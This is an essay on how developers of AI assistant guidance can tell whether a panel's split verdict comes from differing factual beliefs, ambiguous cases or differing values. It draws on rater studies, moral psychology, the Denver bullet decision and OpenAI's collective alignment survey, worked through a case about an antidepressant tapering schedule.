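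Values should also be fairly stable, so researchers can ask for the exchange rate again some weeks later. A stable answer makes a slip or a passing mood less likely, but beliefs can last for decades too. Asking before and after adjudicators read new evidence reveals more. Suppose Bill reads that far more men stop abruptly after a refusal than he had thought, and he changes his vote to yes. If he still requires answering to prevent 300 abrupt stops, the evidence has changed what he expects without changing his priorities. If his figure has dropped to 200, his earlier figure may have partly reflected a belief that the evidence corrected, or he may have come to care more about withdrawal.

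### Three psychiatrists

Two studies released in January 2026 link disagreements about AI safety to differences in people's values or professional outlook. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is about mental health, so its raters faced questions similar to those in the antidepressant case.

The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models wrote 90 responses each. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The factors included empathy, the severity and likelihood of harm, and "boundaries" (how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system). The researchers then interviewed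 each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor, and here it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists' ratings differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for responses about ADHD.

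The psychiatrists disagreed in consistent directions. Expert A gave a higher rating than Expert C in 52 per cent of comparisons and a lower one in only 15 per cent. The interviews suggested that they used different clinical frameworks. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C about whether it suited the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is normative and that better measurement wouldn't resolve it.

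Carelessness is unlikely to explain consistent differences. But a psychiatrist who expects patients to react badly will also give consistently low ratings, and so will one who reads the scale strictly. Something other than values could explain much of what the experts said in their interviews.

| Expert's remark | Possible source |
|---|---|
| B: after a safe but cold response, a person may close the chat and not try again | Belief about consequences |
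| A: reassurance may feel supportive but delay treatment for years | Belief about consequences |
| B: raters have to imagine the user, and may imagine different people | Case ambiguity |
| C: a response that works for one community may be wrong for another | Belief about consequences, or case ambiguity |
| C: only a response with an explicit reminder that it comes from an AI deserves a high grade for boundaries | Reading of the scale, belief about consequences, or values |

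Boundaries are the researchers' main example of a value disagreement. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, whereas C wanted an explicit reminder.

However, the scale required a "clear role statement" for a 4, and it described a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. No level fitted a response that had no disclaimer but didn't overstep. C may have applied the wording more strictly than A did, in which case the disagreement would come from an ambiguous rule. If the researchers had defined a role statement as an explicit sentence, the two experts might have given similar ratings.

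They might still have disagreed about whether an AI system ought to include such a sentence. C's reason was that nobody knows how isolated a user is, whom they might consult or what they will do next, which suggests that C expected a reminder to protect some users. Researchers could ask whether C would still insist on a reminder if a good trial showed that it didn't change what users believed or did. If C said yes, that would be much better evidence of a value than the ratings are.

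The harm ratings are also hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores meant more harm and that C, who gave the highest, saw the responses as both more harmful and less adequate. But on the printed scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed those scales, C considered the responses safer than the others did, and the account of C as consistently stricter is wrong. The severity and likelihood ratings were also so closely correlated (0.91) that they can't show whether an expert thought harm was likely or thought it would be serious.

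The study is good evidence that well-trained people can disagree consistently about AI responses. They plausibly disagree because of their values, but the researchers didn't test this by asking them again with everyone assuming the same facts. Only one person represented each framework, so some of the differences may be peculiar to these three people. Nobody rated a response twice, so the study can't show how stable their judgments were.

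### What predicts ratings of harm?

The other study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), introduced the dataset in which removing inconsistent raters reversed many majority verdicts. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Participants were to assume that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. A language model had written the requests, and the researchers deliberately selected many borderline ones. One of the most divisive requests asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

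Participants also completed questionnaires about their values, moral concerns, empathy and background. The researchers then fitted statistical models to see how much of the variation in ratings different kinds of information could explain.

| Information in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as whether it involved crime or danger to children | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
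| Traits of the rater, including combinations of traits | 6.9% |

People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in ratings was between requests, so traits could explain only a limited share of it. Even so, knowing a rater's background and questionnaire scores would do little to help a developer predict how that person would rate a request.

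The person's other ratings were more useful. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 of a participant's ratings and had it predict the remaining 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.196, compared with 0.254 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. So people have patterns of their own that carry over from one request to another.

Those patterns could reflect stable priorities, general beliefs about who sends such requests, or a habit of choosing high or low numbers. When GPT-4.1 described a participant's "values and beliefs" in words and then made predictions from that description, the error rose to 0.233, so the description lost some of the pattern. It also did not separate values from beliefs.

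Li and colleagues measured participants' values in several ways, but the measures they list don't include what participants expected to happen. A trait may therefore predict harm ratings because people with that trait tend to hold certain factual beliefs. For example, people who have encountered a lot of abuse online may expect more users to misuse an answer. In the self-harm case, one participant may picture a student writing an essay, while another may picture a teenager in danger.

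It would have helped to also ask raters how many of every 100 people who send each request would use the answer to hurt themselves or others, and how serious that harm would be. If people with and without experience of online toxicity gave similar ratings whenever their answers to these questions matched, the disagreement between the two groups would more likely come from different factual beliefs than from different values.

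A developer can't substitute group membership for such questions either. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from earlier research that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement among annotators. Gender, for example, didn't help predict disagreement in several of the studies it cites.

### Values that shape beliefs

Holding beliefs fixed to test for differences in values makes sense only if beliefs and values are separate enough. Critics can object that people's values partly determine what they believe.

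*What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) argues that people often resolve a moral conflict by changing their beliefs about an act's consequences to match how moral they think the act itself is. For example, someone who thinks executions are wrong in themselves avoids an uncomfortable choice by also believing that they don't deter murder. According to *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, Pacific Standard's article about the research, one of the paper's three experiments asked 1,567 visitors to a psychology website about four disputed practices, including capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists. The more moral they thought a practice was in itself, the more good and the less harm they expected from it.

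That result alone could mean that beliefs shape moral judgments. But in another of the experiments, participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or immoral. The essays changed participants' beliefs about the costs and benefits of capital punishment, even though they contained no information about either.

Other researchers have suggested how this might divide whole groups. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, describe how an issue takes on moral significance, people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral views, and those around them reinforce the result. Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) propose that values influence factual beliefs both directly and through people's choice of political party. They note that in any rational model, beliefs would influence values and party preferences instead.

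People may not think it is a mistake to believe something for moral reasons when the evidence doesn't support it. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for such beliefs. Someone might feel obliged to believe that a friend is innocent, for example. An adjudicator who feels obliged to believe the best of users may ignore an instruction to be objective.

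Seeing the evidence first-hand doesn't necessarily resolve a disagreement. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a police officer had deliberately rammed a fleeing driver's car. The US Supreme Court watched a video shot from a police car and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that the danger the driver posed justified deadly force. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but how much danger people saw depended strongly on their cultural worldview, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of the study.

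Bill may have done something similar. If he dislikes chatbots giving medical help, that may be why he expects so many men to skip their doctor. His estimates would then partly reflect his values, and a researcher who recorded them as beliefs would seem to have missed the real source of the disagreement.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Words in the guidance such as "harm" and "manipulation" create another problem, because they describe what somebody does and also imply that it is bad. Suppose the assistant gives the man a vivid, accurate account of withdrawal to scare him out of stopping suddenly. One adjudicator calls this manipulation because it exploits his fear. Another says it can't be manipulation, because it is honest and for his own good. They agree about what the assistant wrote and why, but it isn't obvious whether they disagree about what "manipulation" means or about how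 to treat people.

Annotators may describe the same thing differently when a judgment depends on the description. Fleisig and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Balagopalan and others in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned outfits matching that description. The second group was less likely to say yes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that these annotators were thinking about the consequences, such as a penalty for the wearer. Adjudicators might likewise find "harm" less often if they knew that the label would make an assistant refuse similar requests.

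In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can mean different things by a word and still have a real disagreement. Two people might argue about whether waterboarding is torture while one uses a broad legal definition and the other a narrow one. Each may be right by their own definition, but they still disagree about which definition people should use. This matters because governments ban what they recognise as torture. Plunkett and Sundell call such an argument a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

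Disputes about guidance often have this form. A panel might agree completely once it has a definition of "personal medical advice", whichever definition that is, but the choice of definition determines whether the man receives his schedule. The six people who want him to have it may favour one definition and the four who don't may favour the other, so that they now disagree about the definition instead of the verdict. An author who chooses a definition then takes a side, even if she thinks she is only tidying up the wording.

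Researchers can partly deal with this by asking questions that avoid the disputed word, "manipulation". They could ask whether the assistant told the man anything false, whether it left out anything he would want to know, and whether he would object if he knew why it had described withdrawal so vividly. If adjudicators answer these questions differently, they disagree about facts. If they give the same answers but different verdicts, they probably have different values. If they agree on both the answers and the verdict, and differ only over whether to call what the assistant did manipulation, the dispute matters only if the guidance contains that word. In that case, the researchers should have everyone apply both definitions, then ask which one the guidance ought to use and why.

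Replacing a word like "cruel" with a list of neutral features won't always work. Some philosophers think no such list can match the word, because nobody could apply the word to new cases without understanding why people condemn cruelty. The choice of features can also depend on values. For example, an adjudicator who thinks frightening people is always wrong would want a question about fear. The researchers should therefore let both sides add questions.

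### Do people believe their own estimates?

Researchers can partly measure how values shape beliefs. To test whether adjudicators adjust their estimates to justify their votes, they can randomly assign half the panel to estimate the consequences before voting and the other half to vote first.

Suppose that among people who voted before estimating, those who voted no expect a schedule to make 40 more men in every 100 skip their doctor, while those who voted yes expect 20 more. Among people who estimated first, those who voted no expect 34 more and those who voted yes expect 26. The gap is 8 men instead of 20, which suggests that more than half of the original gap came from people justifying votes they had already cast. Estimating first may also influence the vote, so the researchers should compare the two groups' votes too. Changing the order of the questions can't undo a belief that someone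 adjusted years ago to fit their values.

Another approach is to pay people for accurate answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, 2015) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy did under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers greatly reduced the gap between the parties, and payments for admitting "don't know" reduced it further. They concluded that much of the apparent difference in beliefs came from people supporting their own side.

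An adjudicator has to state a probability, so the payment should make honesty the best policy. One formula that does this, in pounds, is:

$$\text{payment} = 1 - (x - r)^2$$

Here r is the stated probability that a man stops his pills abruptly after a refusal, and x is 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose Bill believes the probability is 0.45 but wants to say 0.1, because that would make his "no" vote look better. If he reports 0.45, he can expect to earn 1 − (0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45²), or about 75p. If he reports 0.1, he can expect 1 − (0.45 × 0.9² + 0.55 × 0.1²), or 63p. Understating the probability costs him an average of 12p per prediction.

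If paying for accuracy brings the two sides' estimates together but they still vote differently, the beliefs they first reported didn't cause the disagreement, and a difference in values is more likely. If their estimates stay apart even when this costs them money, they probably believe what they say, though this doesn't show where the beliefs came from.

Payment also requires an answer that somebody can check. Nobody can pay adjudicators for correctly predicting what men do after a refusal until a study has measured it. Even with a study, people who distrust it may predict its result rather than state their own belief, so their estimates would converge without any change in what they believe.

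### Does it matter where a belief came from?

For many purposes, a developer doesn't need to know how a belief arose. Under the definition by intervention, a disagreement is factual to the extent that giving everyone the same beliefs would remove it, even if people's original beliefs came from their values.

Suppose again that Bill's dislike of chatbots giving medical help leads him to expect that many men will skip their doctor. If his vote depends on that expectation, good evidence could change his vote, and a study is worth paying for. If he would vote no whatever men did, the study would be a waste of money, even if he always gives skipped visits as his reason. Under the definition, his disagreement with Ada is factual in the first case and a difference in values in the second, although his values produced the belief in both.

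When the adjudicator's vote does depend on his factual belief, changing his attitude to chatbots might also have ended the disagreement. Beliefs and values would then each account for all of it.

If people usually judge first and adopt convenient beliefs afterwards, correcting their beliefs should rarely change their verdicts. *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?* (Rampy, 2015) found some support for this in two studies of American politics. In one, liberals and conservatives answered questions about what matters morally while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the other, they read about the government of the United States, Iran or a fictional country violating a minority's rights. Neither group's judgments differed significantly between the versions.

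But changing the country is an indirect way to change somebody's beliefs, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that beliefs had no effect. In the Gallup polls on the death penalty, by contrast, many supporters said that evidence against deterrence would change their minds. How much of a disagreement comes from factual beliefs probably varies by issue, so a developer has to test the panel at hand.

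### When adjudicators distrust the evidence

The definition by intervention is much less useful when nobody can get adjudicators to share beliefs. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) examines lasting moral conflicts over matters such as abortion and pandemic lockdowns. People in these conflicts often disagree about the facts and about who can be trusted to establish them. One group may regard a mental state as a chemical imbalance, while another regards it as normal variation or a spiritual condition. Each may reject the other's evidence because of how it was gathered.

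The antidepressant panel could have the same problem. An adjudicator who thinks that drug companies control research on withdrawal may dismiss a study that found that most men stop abruptly after a refusal. She might vote yes if she believed the study, in which case her disagreement with the yes voters is factual. But showing her more studies of the same kind would not change her vote, so a developer could easily mistake her for someone with different values.

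If a university and a patients' group have independently found the same thing, researchers can check whether distrust is the obstacle by randomly assigning half the panel to read the university's report and half to read the one from the patients' group. If some people change their estimates only when the patients' group is the source, they are reacting to who supplied the evidence. It may then help for both sides to agree in advance on who will run the next study and what result would change their minds.

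Working together may not resolve a factual disagreement. Participants in a dispute about AI risk did so for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates. Lyreskog and colleagues say that some factual disputes are impossible to settle in practice, such as those about the distant past or the effect of an action on future generations.

Trade-off questions can still help, because they ask people only to suppose that certain figures are true. If the adjudicator who distrusts the research gives the same exchange rates as the yes voters, there is no sign that she weighs those outcomes differently than they do. But if she refuses to accept the figures even for the sake of argument, the researchers can't tell whether her vote comes from her beliefs or her values.

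## What should the guidance say once the source is known?

A developer who knows why the antidepressant panel split six to four still has to write guidance for the assistant. The existing rule permits "general health information" and forbids "personal medical advice". Adding "dose schedules are allowed" would satisfy the majority, but whether it is a good amendment depends on why the other four objected.

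### Ask, assume or make the rule conditional

Suppose the panel split because some people pictured a doctor and others didn't, and everyone agrees once the message settles the point. The panel has then reached two verdicts, and the developer can write both into a conditional rule:

> If the user says a doctor has approved the plan, give a standard schedule. If the user says no doctor knows about it, explain the danger of stopping suddenly and don't give a schedule.

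This doesn't cover the man who actually wrote, because he didn't mention a doctor. The assistant could ask him, or it could adopt a default reading and state it, for example by opening with "This assumes your doctor has agreed to the plan."

The better choice depends on who sends such messages. In the earlier example where only the reading differed, answering was worth +6 if a doctor was involved and −2 if not. Let P be the share of senders whose doctor has approved. Suppose that a refusal is worth 0 and that asking lowers the value by 0.5 on average because some men will give up instead of replying.

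| Policy | Average value | P = 0.05 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 8P − 2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and answer only if a doctor approved | 6P − 0.5 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +4.9 |

Asking is best when P is between about 0.08 and 0.75. Above that, so many people have a doctor that the question mostly wastes their time. These figures assume people answer honestly. If P is 0.5 and half of the men without a doctor claim to have one, asking is worth no more than always answering (+2.0 for both).

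Published guidance handles unclear requests similarly, but without the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. A misunderstanding can be harmful when the assistant can act, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, suggests imagining that a thousand different people have sent the same message, then choosing the response that would work best as a policy for all of them.

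A more capable assistant would still need such a policy, because better reasoning wouldn't reveal whether this man has a doctor. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that the assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what outside safeguards exist.

### Define the term or add an example

If the panel knows the facts but disagrees about whether a standard table counts as personal advice, the rule needs a definition:

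> A standard table of dose reductions is general health information, even if the user plans to follow it, but a schedule adjusted to the user's own history is personal medical advice.

A definition applies to every case that fits its words. This one would also allow tables for reducing doses of sedatives, some of which can cause seizures if people stop taking them too fast. The developer should test it on other drugs before adopting it.

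A worked example is narrower. The examples in the Model Spec are often close to a decision boundary, and they usually consist of a short request, a response that complies with the Spec and one that doesn't. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the other first raises ethical questions about starting such a company. OpenAI uses relatively few examples and tries to keep irrelevant complexity out of them.

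For the antidepressant rule, the compliant response could contain the standard table, and the violating response could calculate doses from the man's weight and medical history. The developer should specify in the example request whether a doctor is involved. Otherwise, the guidance will repeat the original ambiguity.

An example also needs a reason. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI guidance with the work of judges, who make a rule's meaning more specific by applying it to varied cases, and whose stated reasons help later judges. Without a reason, readers might conclude from the antidepressant example that tables are always allowed, or that questions about antidepressants always are. Adding "This is allowed because the table is the same for everyone" rules out both readings and gives readers a reason they can apply to the next case.

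OpenAI usefully treats a rule as finished when a reader, given a realistic request, can write a response that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. A developer could test this by having five people write responses they think comply and five others judge whether they do.

When two clear rules conflict, the author has to rank them. OpenAI gives each instruction in the Spec a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. If two rules at the top level, "root", conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is a sensible precaution against catastrophic mistakes, but inaction wouldn't be neutral in the antidepressant case if most men who got no schedule stopped their pills that evening.

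### Record what the rule assumes

Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people who make rules for the future have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A factual split comes from ignorance of fact. If good evidence exists, the developer can show it to the panel and write the rule that the panel then supports. If none exists, the assistant still needs a rule in the meantime, and the developer should record what it depends on:

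> Give a standard schedule.
>
> *Assumption: schedules prevent more abrupt stops than they cause skipped visits to a doctor. No study has measured this. Review the rule when one does, or after twelve months.*

The condition for revisiting the rule can be more precise. Suppose everyone agrees that a schedule leads 30 more men in every 100 to skip their doctor. Ada weighs the two outcomes equally, so she favours schedules if they prevent more than 30 abrupt stops per 100 men. Bill minds a skipped visit more, so he favours them only if they prevent more than 45.

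| Abrupt stops prevented per 100 men | What the finding would mean for the rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | Both would refuse, so the developer should reverse the rule |
| 30 to 45 | They agree on the facts but still disagree about the rule |
| More than 45 | Both would answer, so the developer should keep the rule |

If the developer writes these thresholds down before the study, neither side can move them after seeing the result.

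The assistant doesn't have to act on any of this. In its Model Spec, OpenAI puts commentary that doesn't directly instruct the model in separate blocks, and a developer could keep such assumptions in similar blocks.

The assumptions behind guidance can go out of date. OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering difficult calculation questions, because earlier models might not have done so unprompted. By March 2026, OpenAI reported that newer models learned this during training. An August 2026 update to the Spec removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A developer can notice such a change by testing the model, but nobody sees what the man does after the conversation ends, so a rule that depends on his behaviour needs a review date.

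An assistant also has to talk about disputed facts, such as when the man claims that nobody ever has trouble coming off these pills. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and the August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to state clear evidence plainly, even when people won't welcome it, and to be reticent mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Treating those two kinds of disagreement alike is reasonable in conversation, but a developer writing a rule should keep them apart, because only ambiguous evidence calls for a study.

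### How Denver chose a bullet

In the mid-1970s, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact, to stop attackers more reliably. Critics objected that hollow points would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman argued in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976) that the dispute had forced officials to act as amateur ballistics experts and had drawn ballistics experts into making policy.

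The researchers separated the two jobs. People's concerns came down to how well a bullet stopped someone, how badly it injured them and how much it endangered bystanders. Officials and citizens judged how acceptable they found imaginary bullets described only by these three qualities, and the researchers calculated from those judgments how much weight people gave each quality. Technical experts then rated real bullets on the same qualities without having to decide which was acceptable. In simplified form, a formula combined the two sets of judgments:

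$$A_b = w_s S_b - w_i I_b - w_t T_b$$

A is the acceptability of bullet b. S, I and T are the experts' ratings of its stopping power, severity of injury and threat to bystanders, and each w is the weight officials and citizens gave that quality. The procedure identified a bullet that, compared with the standard one, the experts rated better at stopping people and less likely to injure them severely, and the city council accepted it.

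A developer could ask clinicians what each response would lead men to do, and ask the panel only how much those outcomes matter. Doing this for several responses might reveal one that both sides can accept. These invented figures compare two responses with a bare refusal, using Ada's and Bill's weights.

| Response | Abrupt stops prevented per 100 men | Extra skipped visits per 100 men | Ada's total | Bill's total |
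|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a schedule | 35 | 30 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Explains the danger of stopping suddenly, outlines how slow reductions usually work and offers to draft a message to his doctor | 30 | 10 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

Both prefer the second response, although their weights haven't changed. The panel missed it because it voted only on whether to give the schedule.

The method is harder to use for chatbots than for bullets, because people can test a bullet in a laboratory, while a clinician's estimate of what men do after a refusal may be little better than Bill's. Experts' values also affect their estimates, which is one reason to publish the estimates and consult more than one expert. The formula, like any weighted sum, cannot express an absolute prohibition.

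It also doesn't settle whose weights to use. If the only choices were the schedule and a bare refusal, a developer might average Ada's and Bill's weights. A skipped visit would then have a weight of 12.5, and the schedule's total would be 3.5 − 3.75 = −0.25. The assistant would refuse, so Bill would get exactly what he wanted, even though averaging looks neutral. Denver had an elected council to make such a choice, but an AI company's users don't elect anyone to make it.

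### Choose between values openly

Hart's "indeterminacy of aim" remains when people agree on the facts but want different things. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values, so somebody has to choose. The choice can take several forms.

| Form | Possible rule for the antidepressant case |
|---|---|
| Default | Give a standard schedule with a warning, unless the company running the service has turned this off |
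| Permitted range | Giving a standard schedule and declining with an explanation of withdrawal are both acceptable |
| User control | Explain the risks, then give the schedule if the user still wants it |
| Fair account of several views | If the user asks whether people should stop without a doctor, set out the main views and the reasons for them |

Much of the Model Spec consists of defaults. Context alone can override the weakest of these, called guidelines, so a user who wants the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask it to swear. Stronger defaults apply unless a user or developer explicitly overrides them. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. That preference favors autonomy over protection, and some members of the antidepressant panel would object to it.

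User control has the same problem. It works well when people disagree about tone or length, because each user can have what they like without affecting anyone else. But the four who voted no think the man shouldn't get a schedule from a chatbot just because he wants one, so letting him decide gives the six who voted yes everything they asked for.

Guidance that permits a range of responses avoids declaring either side wrong, but two people who send identical messages may get different responses for no reason either could discover. A range makes more sense when each service can choose its own point within it and tell its users what it chose.

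A fair account of both views suits requests for an opinion. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes an assistant that balances having no agenda of its own with giving critical feedback when appropriate. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude usually keeps its opinion on divisive questions such as abortion to itself but is willing to explain the arguments. Neither approach settles what an assistant should do when a user asks for a schedule, because only describing both views would amount to a refusal.

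Whichever form the developer picks, the rule should state the choice explicitly. Everyone on a panel of ten might vote for "Act in the user's best interests" and still disagree about what it requires. OpenAI wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. People who work for the same company probably share more assumptions than the public does, so a developer shouldn't count on a wider panel to do the same. If the panel can't agree, the record should include the vote, the losing side's reasons and the name of whoever made the decision.

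For actions with side effects, OpenAI has the model weigh several considerations, including whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the goal. This gives the model flexibility in situations nobody foresaw. But if a panel has split over how much two considerations matter, listing both without ranking them leaves the choice to the assistant and can hide the fact that there is a choice to make.

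### When the guidance should stay as it is

If some people voted no because they thought the question was whether the man ought to stop his medication, the developer should correct the instructions to adjudicators and leave the guidance alone:

> Judge the assistant's response. Don't judge whether the man should stop taking his pills.

A practice case with an obvious answer would show who still misunderstands the task. Everyone who saw the old instructions should then vote again, including the majority who voted yes, because some of them may have misread the question too. Correcting only the dissenters would produce agreement whether or not they had made a mistake.

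### What a wrong match costs

Suppose 10,000 men a year send the message, and the developer settles the matter by a vote, which Ada's side wins. She expects schedules to prevent 5,000 abrupt stops and cause 2,000 skipped visits, a gain of 30,000 points by her weights. If Bill's beliefs are right, schedules prevent only 2,000 abrupt stops and cause 4,000 skipped visits, a loss of 20,000 points *by Ada's own weights*. In that case, the winners got a policy they would have rejected if they had known its effects. Since the record shows only that the majority valued autonomy more, nobody has a reason to check whose beliefs about those effects are right.

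The opposite mistake is to treat a disagreement about values as if more evidence would settle it. The developer pays for a study, waits a year and gets the same six-to-four vote. Meanwhile, the old rule stays in force, so the delay benefits whoever prefers that rule.

Adding detail to a case that everyone already reads the same way can make the resulting guidance worse. Say the panel knows that the man is acting alone, and the developer adds that he is a 41-year-old teacher. The vote doesn't change, but the developer now has a verdict about a 41-year-old teacher and may include his age in the rule. The assistant might then start asking people their age before it answers. Extra context may even slightly increase disagreement, as it seemed to when researchers added it to every item in a rating task.

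New wording can also hide a disagreement about facts or values. Everyone applying the new definition may label the schedule as allowed, but the four who objected will object again when the definition doesn't cover the next case.

Some of these mistakes are harder to undo than others. A developer can drop an unnecessary clarifying question the following week. A rule that users can't override is harder to correct, because fewer people will see what happens without it. When the tests leave two sources about equally likely, it makes sense to try the more reversible remedy first and set a date to review it.

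### What OpenAI did with a thousand people's rankings

OpenAI's collective alignment survey, the one behind CoVal, was published in August 2025 and gives some idea of how much of this sorting a developer does in practice. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four responses to each of at least five invented requests. A model wrote three of the responses to represent different realistic opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the other. Participants had to read English but could give their reasons in their native language.

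Participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. This "Model Spec Ranker" agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time on average when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

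The 80 per cent figure covers only part of the Spec, because OpenAI based the requests on principles that people could plausibly consider subjective, such as "Be empathetic" and "Avoid overstepping". It also depends on how the ranker read those principles. For example, OpenAI says that a statement that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to quite different rankings, depending on how it is read. The ranker's earlier training included human preference data, which may have made it agree with people more often than the Spec's wording justified.

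Participants can also disagree with each other often even when most of them agree with the Spec. If 80 per cent of people sided with the ranker on each choice between two responses, two people picked at random would disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time.

OpenAI turned the largest gaps into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and kept the wording that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But having a researcher read every response would be impractical with a much larger group.

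OpenAI then sorted the proposals into *clarifications*, where participants wanted something that fitted the Spec's principles but that its wording left open to interpretation, and *changes of principle*, where they wanted something the principles didn't support. Changes were less likely to succeed if they affected rules with higher authority.

One clarification concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a company summary of the exercise, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI says the next release of the Spec, in September 2025, included several improvements based on the survey.

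Both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report that OpenAI didn't adopt two other proposals. Many participants favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. This fitted OpenAI's stated intentions, but the company postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

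Neither decision shows that OpenAI and the public had different values. People who ranked responses to a single request may never have considered what would happen if a campaign sent a million tailored messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the study measured preferences on specific prompts and may not have taken such wider effects into account. It could have described the risk to participants and asked them to rank the responses again. If most had changed their minds, the disagreement would have been at least partly factual. On erotica, the two sides seem to have agreed about the aim, so the remaining question was which safeguards would be good enough. A condition for revisiting the rule could specify those safeguards and the tests they would have to pass.

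"Change of principle" covers both people who would give more weight to free expression and people who expect less harm from it. Only the second group might change their minds after seeing evidence, so the category is too broad to show which remedy a proposal needs.

OpenAI acknowledges other limits. The sample was small relative to the world's population and excluded people who couldn't read English. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. They didn't see the final wording, so it may not match what they meant. OpenAI also worried that a heavily automated process might lack legitimacy.

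The exercise also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left disagreements among participants for later research, and raised the possibility of several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different system of values. Such disagreements matter most in hard cases, so the exercise is more useful for finding where a fairly united public differs from the Spec than for deciding what to write when the public is divided.

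### An order of work

The tests range from asking the same people a few more questions to doing new research. A developer can work through them roughly from least to most effort, and stop once nearly everyone agrees on new cases of the same kind.

1. Read any comments and ask a few people on each side what question they thought they were answering. If some misunderstood, correct the instructions and repeat the vote.
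2. Ask everyone what they pictured. Fill in the details that differed, both ways, and write a conditional rule if that ends the split.
3. Ask a separate group whether the existing rule allows the response. If they disagree, test two definitions and choose one openly.
4. Send out one questionnaire with estimates of the consequences, what-if questions and trade-offs. Include a response that nobody has voted on yet.
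5. If the estimates differ, look for existing evidence and show it to a random half of the panel.
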